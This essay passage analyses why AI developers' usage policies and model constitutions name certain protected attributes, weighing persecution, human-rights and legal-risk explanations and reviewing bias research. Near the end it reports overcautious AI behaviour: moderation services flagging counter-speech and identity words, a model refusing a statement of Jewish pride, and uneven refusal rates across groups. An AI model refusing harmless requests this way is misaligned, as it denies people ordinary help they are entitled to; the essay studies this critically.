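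Persecution is the only one of the four explanations compared here that predicts both the inclusion of caste and the omission of age. Dalits have suffered centuries of exclusion and violence. Old people face prejudice, but they have rarely been a hereditary underclass, and in most societies they have held much of the power. Persecution also fits the inclusion of disability, because American states sterilised tens of thousands of disabled people in the twentieth century and Nazi Germany murdered far more. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic took until November 2026 to name disability.

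The persecution explanation fails worst on political opinion. In 1965–66 the Indonesian army and its allies killed at least half a million people as communists or suspected communists. Even a drafter who thought only of American history would remember that employers dismissed or blacklisted thousands of people over suspected communist sympathies in the 1940s and 1950s.

International legal definitions of persecution include political opinion, which makes its omission more conspicuous. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people who fear persecution because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. The 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court lists political, racial, national, ethnic, cultural, religious and gender grounds. Neither lists age or disability. A developer who had worked from these definitions would almost certainly have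 included political opinion.

Language and class are also difficult for the explanation. American boarding schools punished Native American children for speaking their own languages well into the twentieth century, and English and American vagrancy laws made it a crime to be poor and without work. A defender can say ethnicity already covers most language minorities. That is plausible for the boarding schools, which were meant to destroy Native cultures as a whole. Class is harder to fit under another heading. Caste covers a hereditary form of it, but a poor white family from Appalachia does not belong to a caste in the usual sense.

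The lists also protect groups with no such history of persecution in the United States. They name general categories such as race and religion rather than specific groups such as Black people, Jews or Muslims. In OpenAI's examples, the assistant refuses to list reasons for putting Christians in camps and leaves a ban on white people out of a roommate advertisement. If the drafters had based protection on past persecution, they could have written a rule that covered only subordinate groups.

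Defenders of symmetrical rules have two good answers. First, a company that protected only subordinate groups would have to rank groups in every country, and Christians are a majority in the United States but a persecuted minority in Pakistan. A symmetrical rule avoids that task and still protects the groups that prompted the rule. Second, under Moreau's theory, someone refused a home for being white may lose a basic good even if white people are not a subordinate group. These answers explain why a rule would protect majorities, but they do not explain how the lists treat political opinion, since a symmetrical rule could protect conservatives and socialists alike.

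### Human rights and Claude's first constitution

The human-rights explanation has direct textual support, though for a different kind of document. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (9 May 2023) lists the principles used to train Claude. Under one of them, the model should prefer the response that is "least racist and sexist" and least discriminatory on the basis of language, religion, political or other opinion, national or social origin, property, birth or other status. These grounds match Article 2 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in the same order, except that "racist and sexist" replaces "race, colour, sex".

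Anthropic first had the model criticise and rewrite its own answers, using one principle at a time. It then trained the model further on a model's judgements, instead of human ratings, about which of two answers better satisfied a principle. If training used each of the 58 published principles equally often, the one with the Declaration's grounds would have guided about 1.7 per cent of these judgements. Racism and sexism appear in four principles, but language, property and birth appear as grounds of discrimination only in that one.

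Anthropic said it chose the Declaration because representatives of different legal and cultural traditions had drafted it and all 193 UN members had ratified it "at least in part". States do not ratify declarations, but every UN member has ratified at least one of the later human-rights treaties, so Anthropic may have been thinking of those. The mistake suggests that no human-rights lawyer had checked the explanation, though it does not make the motive less sincere.

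The customer usage policy that took effect four months later left out the Declaration's grounds of language, political opinion, social origin, property and birth. It included sexual orientation, which the Declaration does not name. The company therefore did not reuse the list of human-rights grounds it had published.

There are several possible reasons for the split. Different staff may have written the two texts, with researchers working on the constitution and lawyers or policy staff on the contract. A principle used to compare two answers also sets no fixed limit, so "least discriminatory based on property" cannot put a bank in breach of contract for asking about an applicant's income, while a usage policy that listed property could. And users cannot easily hold Anthropic to a training principle, whereas a customer whose account it closes can cite the policy to challenge the decision.

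Google's documents show a similar contrast. Its 2018 principles listed income and political belief, which correspond roughly to the treaty grounds of property and political opinion, but its content filter for customers lists no attributes. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, but both examples are consistent with developers listing more grounds in statements of values than in rules they have to enforce.

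The 2023 constitution also supports the copying explanation. Its other sources include Apple's terms of service and the rules for Sparrow, a chatbot built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Anthropic defended this borrowing as adopting best practices "rather than reinventing the wheel each time". It seems to have treated the Declaration in much the same way, since it did not add disability or sexual orientation to the 1948 grounds. Apple's terms are a legal document that protects Apple, so one source of Claude's moral principles was partly a response to legal risk.

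Anthropic also gives a technical reason for brevity. It found that a broad principle against "toxic, racist, or sexist" responses worked very well, while much longer and more specific principles tended to make training less effective. A developer could therefore name only two or three forms of prejudice and rely on the model to generalise. That would help to explain a short list in a training document, but not in a customer contract, which isn't used for training.

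Anthropic replaced the constitution in January 2026. Fortune (2026) contrasts the earlier list of principles with the new document, which focuses on Claude's helpfulness and includes a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on help with biological weapons. Askell and Carlsmith wrote much of the text (*Claude's constitution*). Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* calls it the final authority on how Claude should behave and says that all other training must be consistent with it. That authority does not extend to customers, and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) exempts some models built for specialised uses.

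In November 2026, Anthropic added disability and caste to the list in its usage policy. Neither attribute is in the Declaration's list. The company again left out political opinion, property and language, although they were in the constitution it had used to train a model three years before.

A defender of the human-rights explanation could argue that the Declaration is the wrong standard for a clause about customers. The UN's guiding principles on business, which Google, Meta and Microsoft have endorsed, refer companies to the main human-rights texts and to the core standards of the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency. The agency's 1958 convention on discrimination at work lists race, colour, sex, religion, political opinion, national extraction and social origin. Like Anthropic's list, it omits language, property and birth. Counting colour as part of race leaves six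 grounds, and Anthropic's list includes five of them if caste counts as social origin.

The convention offers the best case for the human-rights explanation, and it explains most of the omissions that the Declaration does not. Anthropic leaves out one of the convention's grounds, political opinion. An American lawyer would have little reason to follow the convention, because the United States has not ratified it. But a company committed to international labour standards would have no obvious reason to leave out political opinion.

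### How the moral explanations compare with legal risk

The table shows what each explanation predicts for seven attributes. OpenAI's classifier and Anthropic's current discrimination clause agree on all seven. "Legal risk" means the developer's exposure in the United States. Several entries are judgements that a defender of one of the explanations could dispute.

| Attribute | On the two lists | Harm | Persecution | Human rights | Legal risk |
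|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability | Named | Name | Name | Name | Name |
| Sexual orientation | Named | Name | Name | Name | Name |
| Caste | Named | Name | Name | Name | Omit |
| Age | Not named | Name | Omit | Name | Name |
| Language | Not named | Unclear | Name | Name | Omit |
| Political opinion | Not named | Unclear | Name | Name | Omit |
| Poverty or property | Not named | Name | Name | Name | Omit |

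Legal risk correctly predicts five of the seven, persecution four and human rights three. Harm makes a clear prediction for only five, and three of those are correct. The other two are open to real doubt. For example, when Iyengar and Westwood asked Americans to choose between fictitious scholarship applicants in *Fear and Loathing across Party Lines* (2015), about four in five partisans picked the one from their own party. This is evidence of harmful political bias, but a rule against it might also stop models from helping people criticise their opponents.

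The lead for legal risk is fragile. If ethnicity already covers language, and caste covers the worst forms of class prejudice, persecution makes no clear prediction for the language and class rows. It then gets four of the remaining five right, missing only political opinion. Three of legal risk's five correct predictions are omissions, which are easier to predict than an unusual entry because short lists omit almost everything. Copying from Facebook's early rules would produce the same three omissions.

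The persecution and legal-risk explanations fail on different rows. Persecution correctly predicts every attribute the developers named, and legal risk correctly predicts every omission except age. A combined explanation fits all seven rows, but only because it was built to fit them. It holds that developers name attributes with a history of persecution unless doing so would restrict customers' lawful business or create a promise that the law does not require.

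Gender identity is a better test of the combined explanation because it is not in the table. Transgender people have a long history of persecution, federal employment law has protected them since *Bostock*, and few customers have a lawful business reason to discriminate against them. The combined explanation therefore predicts that both companies would name gender identity, but neither does. Someone defending the explanation has to argue that the companies meant "gender" to include it, or that political controversy kept it off the lists.

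## If a list follows legal risk, is it a worse list?

A list of protected attributes covers the same people whether a developer wrote it out of principle or fear of lawsuits, so the motive alone doesn't make it worse. But a developer guided by American legal risk will tend to overlook people who have no claim under American law, and has a reason to drop an attribute if the law stops protecting it. How much that matters depends on how well the law identifies the people who need protection.

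### Origin and justification

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim or a rule only because of where it came from. A restaurant owner may clean the kitchen only because he fears the inspectors, but the kitchen is still clean. In February 1964 Howard Smith, a Virginia congressman who opposed the civil-rights bill, proposed the amendment that added "sex" to its Title VII. Historians disagree about whether he meant to sink the bill. Even if he did, his motive is no argument against protecting women at work.

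The reason behind a list matters when it helps predict what will happen next. A restaurant owner who cleans only for inspectors will probably neglect the places they never check, and he may stop cleaning if the city ends inspections. Similarly, a developer that thinks only about American lawsuits will probably miss forms of prejudice that nobody can sue over in the United States.

The reason a developer chose the attributes on its list also affects how far others should rely on it. A start-up that adopts Anthropic's eight attributes may assume that experts picked the ones that matter most. If lawyers picked them to limit Anthropic's liability, the start-up can learn a lot from the list about which kinds of discrimination lead to lawsuits, but little about which do the most harm.

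### The case for following the law

The best reason for a company to follow civil-rights statutes is that they came out of long public argument. Opponents of the Civil Rights Act held up the Senate for 60 working days in 1964 before 71 senators voted to end the debate. Congress rejected proposals to add age to the act, told the labor secretary to study the question, and passed a separate age statute in 1967 after he reported. A drafter at an AI company who adds caste or leaves out age doesn't have to persuade a legislature and can't be voted out.

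On this view, a private company lacks the standing to choose other grounds. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama add that a few companies dominate the chatbot market, so users who dislike a rule have few alternatives.

But the argument supports treating the statutes only as a minimum. When Congress forbade employers to discriminate on certain grounds, it left them free to forbid more in their own rules, so a developer that adds caste to its list does not overrule a democratic decision. The argument also gives American statutes no special authority over users in India or Brazil, who had no vote on them. A company that took democratic authority seriously would look to each country's own law.

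The law can also lag behind public opinion. In Gallup's polls, 56 per cent of Americans said in 1977 that gay people should have equal job opportunities, and 89 per cent said so in 2008. The Supreme Court did not hold that Title VII protected gay workers until 2020.

Courts have narrowed statutes too. In *General Electric v. Gilbert* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a company's disability plan could exclude pregnancy without discriminating by sex. In *Sutton v. United Air Lines* (1999), it held that two severely short-sighted sisters who had applied to be pilots were not disabled, because glasses corrected their sight. Congress overturned the pregnancy ruling after two years and the disability ruling after nine. A defender of the law can fairly say that the democratic process corrected these rulings. But until then, a company that followed them closely would have withdrawn its own protection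 when workers could no longer get help from a court.

### When companies help to define compliance

Following the law is less straightforward if companies influence what it means. In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) argues that employers have influenced the meaning of American civil-rights law through a process she calls legal endogeneity.

The process starts with an ambiguous statute. Title VII forbids discrimination but gives employers little detail about how to avoid it. Lawyers and personnel managers respond with written policies, training and grievance procedures, and other employers copy these until they seem the normal way to obey the law. Edelman calls them symbolic structures, because they signal compliance whether or not they reduce discrimination. When a worker sues, the employer offers them as evidence that it treats people fairly. Judges gradually accept that evidence, often without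 asking whether the structures work.

Frank Dobbin's review of *Working Law* gives the example of grievance procedures for harassment, which employers repeatedly cited in court as a defence. In 1998 the Supreme Court made them part of the law. An employer can escape liability for some harassment by supervisors if it took reasonable care to prevent the harassment and the victim unreasonably failed to use its complaints procedure.

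Edelman and four colleagues tested the theory in *When Organizations Rule* (2011), using 1,024 federal civil-rights opinions spanning 35 years. They found that judges' deference grew over time and was strongest when plaintiffs had little power. Hetzler's review of *Working Law* repeats Edelman's description of corporate diversity programmes as "little more than cosmetic compliance". *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) discusses when such structures might nevertheless be effective.

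Edelman wrote about employers before chatbots were in wide use, so applying her account to attribute lists extends it. The early steps of her account fit AI developers. Courts have not settled when a software supplier is responsible for discrimination, developers borrow one another's wording, and a list costs almost nothing to publish. A developer in Workday's position could show its list to a judge as proof that it takes discrimination seriously.

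The final step has not happened. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Judge Lin looked at what the software allegedly did, not at what its maker's policy said. Colorado's new AI law gives weight to the decisions that usage policies prohibit, but not to the attributes they name. No judge could decide that age is unprotected because Anthropic omits it from its list, since a statute names it. The lists could have more influence on what counts as reasonable care, where statutes leave room for interpretation. If they did, a short list would carry little legal risk partly because developers had made short lists normal.

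### Who loses from a list shaped by risk

Anthropic already requires customers to obey the law, so its list matters most to people the law does not protect. A drafter thinking about lawsuits has the least reason to consider those people.

Many of these people live outside the United States. French law forbids discrimination based on economic vulnerability, place of residence, political opinion and the ability to speak a language other than French. Northern Ireland has banned job discrimination based on political opinion since 1976, because politics there largely follows the divide between Catholics and Protestants. Anthropic's discrimination clause names none of these grounds, so an applicant it leaves out can rely on local law in France or Northern Ireland, but not in a country that has no such law or doesn't enforce it.

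Americans who face prejudice over their language, class or opinions are in a similar position. Someone whom a private employer rejects for having a working-class accent, living at a homeless shelter's address or wearing a political party's badge generally has no claim under federal employment law.

The loss is real but easy to exaggerate, because a rejected applicant cannot enforce a usage policy. At best, the developer finds out what the employer did and closes the employer's account.

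### Does naming an attribute change what models do?

No published study appears to have tested a model before and after its developer added an attribute to a list, so the evidence about the effect of lists is all indirect. Kumar and colleagues found similar refusal rates for race and political affiliation, which suggests that lists have little effect.

Naming an attribute can matter a great deal if the name reaches the model. Chen, Tang and Storer (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o to write programs that predict people's income, credit risk or likelihood of reoffending from personal data. They changed one attribute of each person and counted a program as biased if this altered the result for more than about 10 per cent of people. Of the programs that predicted income, 99 per cent were biased by age, 93 per cent by marital status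 and 78 per cent by sex, but none by race. When the prompt stated which attribute was protected, none of the programs was biased by that attribute.

That perfect score is weak evidence of fairness, because the model tended to stop using the named attribute, and a program that ignores sex cannot change its answer when sex changes. Such a program could still disadvantage women through related information, such as a person's role in the household. The good default result for race was fragile. In the data on reoffending, the share of programs biased by race rose from 7 to 80 per cent when the researchers began by asking the model which attributes it needed.

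The same study shows how a list can limit a test. For credit risk, Chen and colleagues treated only sex as protected, although the European and German laws they cited also cover age. Yet in their preliminary test, 94 per cent of the credit programs treated people differently by age.

A usage policy works differently from a prompt, because the customer agrees to it and the model may never see it. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, offer a better comparison, since their prompts did not say which attributes were protected. They asked five models for jokes by a member of one group about a member of another, then swapped the two groups. Their measure was

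gap = |R(A→B) − R(B→A)|

where R(A→B) is the percentage of requests the model refused when a member of group A joked about group B. The table gives the pair with the largest gap in each category for two models from 2024, alongside the lists of that time.

| Attribute and pair | Claude 3.5 Haiku, gap in points | Named in Anthropic's discrimination clause | GPT-4o, gap in points | Named in OpenAI's classifier |
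|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth: poor, wealthy | 67.5 | No | 58.8 | No |
| Disability: disabled, able-bodied | 50.0 | No | 47.5 | Yes |
| Nationality: Yemeni, American | 46.3 | Yes | 23.8 | Yes |
| Sexual orientation: gay, straight | 45.0 | Yes | 37.5 | Yes |
| Profession: janitor, software engineer | 33.8 | No | 27.5 | No |
| Sex: female, male | 32.5 | Yes | 25.0 | Yes |
| Religion: Jewish, atheist | 31.3 | Yes | 15.0 | Yes |
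| Age: senior citizen, teenager | 31.3 | No | 10.0 | No |
| Body: fat, skinny | 27.5 | No | 43.8 | No |
| Race: Black, White | 16.3 | Yes | 43.8 | Yes |

In every row, the models more readily allowed the first group to mock the second than the reverse. Claude's average gap is 34 points for named attributes and 42 for unnamed ones, while GPT-4o's is 32 and 35. Both models had their largest gap between mocking the rich and mocking the poor, although neither company named wealth.

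These gaps do not measure how well a model protects anyone. A model that refused every joke about race, whichever group it targeted, would have a gap of zero. The averages also depend on the most extreme pair in each category. But the results are evidence against the idea that models are sensitive only to the attributes on their developers' lists.

Naming an attribute also does not produce equal treatment of the groups within it. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, inserted the names of 41 groups into 800 harmful requests and sent them to models from Google, OpenAI and Meta. Among 21 nationalities, the models refused requests about Mexicans especially often and those about Americans, Canadians and French people least. Among religions, they refused most often for Jews and Muslims and least often for Taoists. Extra caution about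 groups that face more hatred may be reasonable, but having "religion" on a list cannot explain why models are more cautious about some religions than others.

Older and narrower tests show no clearer pattern. *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?* (2024) tested models such as Llama and Mistral and found that they refused prompts about religion less often than prompts about any other category, though almost every developer's list names religion. In an Indian hiring test, *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found that models might leave out surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes when they invented candidates. The models showed little or no bias when they matched candidates to a clear job description, so the task may matter more than any list.

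Concentrating on named attributes could even harm people whom a list leaves out. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tried to reduce bias about race, religion, gender or profession, one at a time, in ten small models. They scored each model on all four with

score = coherence × min(s, 100 − s) / 50

where coherence is the percentage of cases in which the model preferred a meaningful sentence to an irrelevant one, and s is the percentage in which it preferred a stereotype to its opposite. An ideal model scores 100, with perfect coherence and s at 50. The score improved significantly on the targeted attribute in only 20.6 per cent of tests. On the other attributes it fell significantly in 31.5 per cent. A lower score can mean that a model became less coherent, not more prejudiced, and the largest of these models had only seven billion parameters.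 Still, a developer that tests only the attributes on its list would not notice such side effects.

### Three ways to draft a list

A developer can write a closed list, add an open-ended clause, or adopt a general test for recognising new grounds. These methods differ in how they treat poverty. For example, a landlord might use a model to reject every applicant who has ever been homeless.

A rule with a closed list, like that of OpenAI's classifier, does not cover the landlord, because poverty is not on the list. Everyone can see where the boundary is, but people left out must wait for a revision, as disabled people did for more than three years before Anthropic named disability.

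Anthropic's old clause, "any other identifying trait", could have covered the landlord if someone at the company thought homelessness was such a trait. Under the current wording, the company would have to decide that homelessness is a "protected attribute". Both clauses let the company judge case by case without explaining why homelessness qualifies and height does not.

Canadian constitutional law has a more disciplined way to add grounds. Section 15 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms lists race, national or ethnic origin, colour, religion, sex, age, and mental or physical disability. Courts can add an "analogous" ground if it resembles these. In *Corbiere v. Canada* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada said that an analogous ground is usually a characteristic that people cannot change, or can change only with unacceptable harm to their identity. Canadian courts have accepted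 citizenship, marital status and sexual orientation. Once the Supreme Court accepts a ground, that ground remains available in later cases. The Charter binds governments, so a developer that used this method would be doing so voluntarily.

Poverty fits this test poorly, because people can escape it and few regard it as part of who they are. Canadian courts have mostly refused to recognise it as a protected ground, although Ontario's Court of Appeal accepted the receipt of welfare as one in *Falkiner v. Ontario* (2002). The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights does recognise economic and social situation, using a test that gives more weight to marginalisation. A developer that adopts a general test must therefore choose which one, and that choice may determine whether the landlord breaks the rule.

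A published test has the advantage of committing the developer to reasons that also apply to other attributes. If religion qualifies because nobody should have to give up a deep conviction to get a job, the developer has to explain why political conviction does not. For a usage policy, a closed list with a published test for additions probably works best. Customers would know the current rule, and people left off the list could use the test to argue for inclusion. A company could still apply its own test dishonestly, but critics could show that more easily if the test were public.

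### The free-speech objection

Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama object to rules on hatred that are vague or cover too many groups. They borrow a standard from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, under which a restriction on speech must be precise enough for people to adjust their behaviour to it. "Any other identifying trait" fails that standard. They also worry that vague rules leave a company with no clear text to cite when a government informally pressures it to suppress something.

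Their concern about breadth comes from social media, where the average number of protected categories on eight major platforms rose from fewer than five in 2011 to 12 in 2020. They argue that chatbots need fewer restrictions than platforms do, because a chatbot normally gives its answer only to the person who asked.

Article 19 does not bind private companies, but customers who could lose their accounts still have a good claim to know the rule, so the objection to vagueness is strong. It applies more to open-ended clauses than to long lists, since a closed list of 12 attributes is clear. It is also weaker against rules on discrimination than against rules on speech, since a landlord who rejects homeless applicants is refusing them housing rather than expressing an opinion.

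Breadth is a more serious problem for rules on hatred, because filters make mistakes about the groups they are meant to protect. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (*Lost in Moderation*, 2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that the services often treated identity words such as "black" as signs of hate. The services flagged too much counter-speech and too many reclaimed slurs, but missed coded abuse, especially of LGBT people. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes a Llama-3 model that refused to respond to a statement of pride in being Jewish.

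A longer list could cause more of these errors, because more words would trigger a filter. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama suggest that developers could give users more control over what they see, which would make a false alarm less harmful. A more exact definition of hateful content would also help. Shortening the list would be a poor fix, because a filter that no longer covered religion would also stop flagging real abuse of Jews and Muslims as hate.
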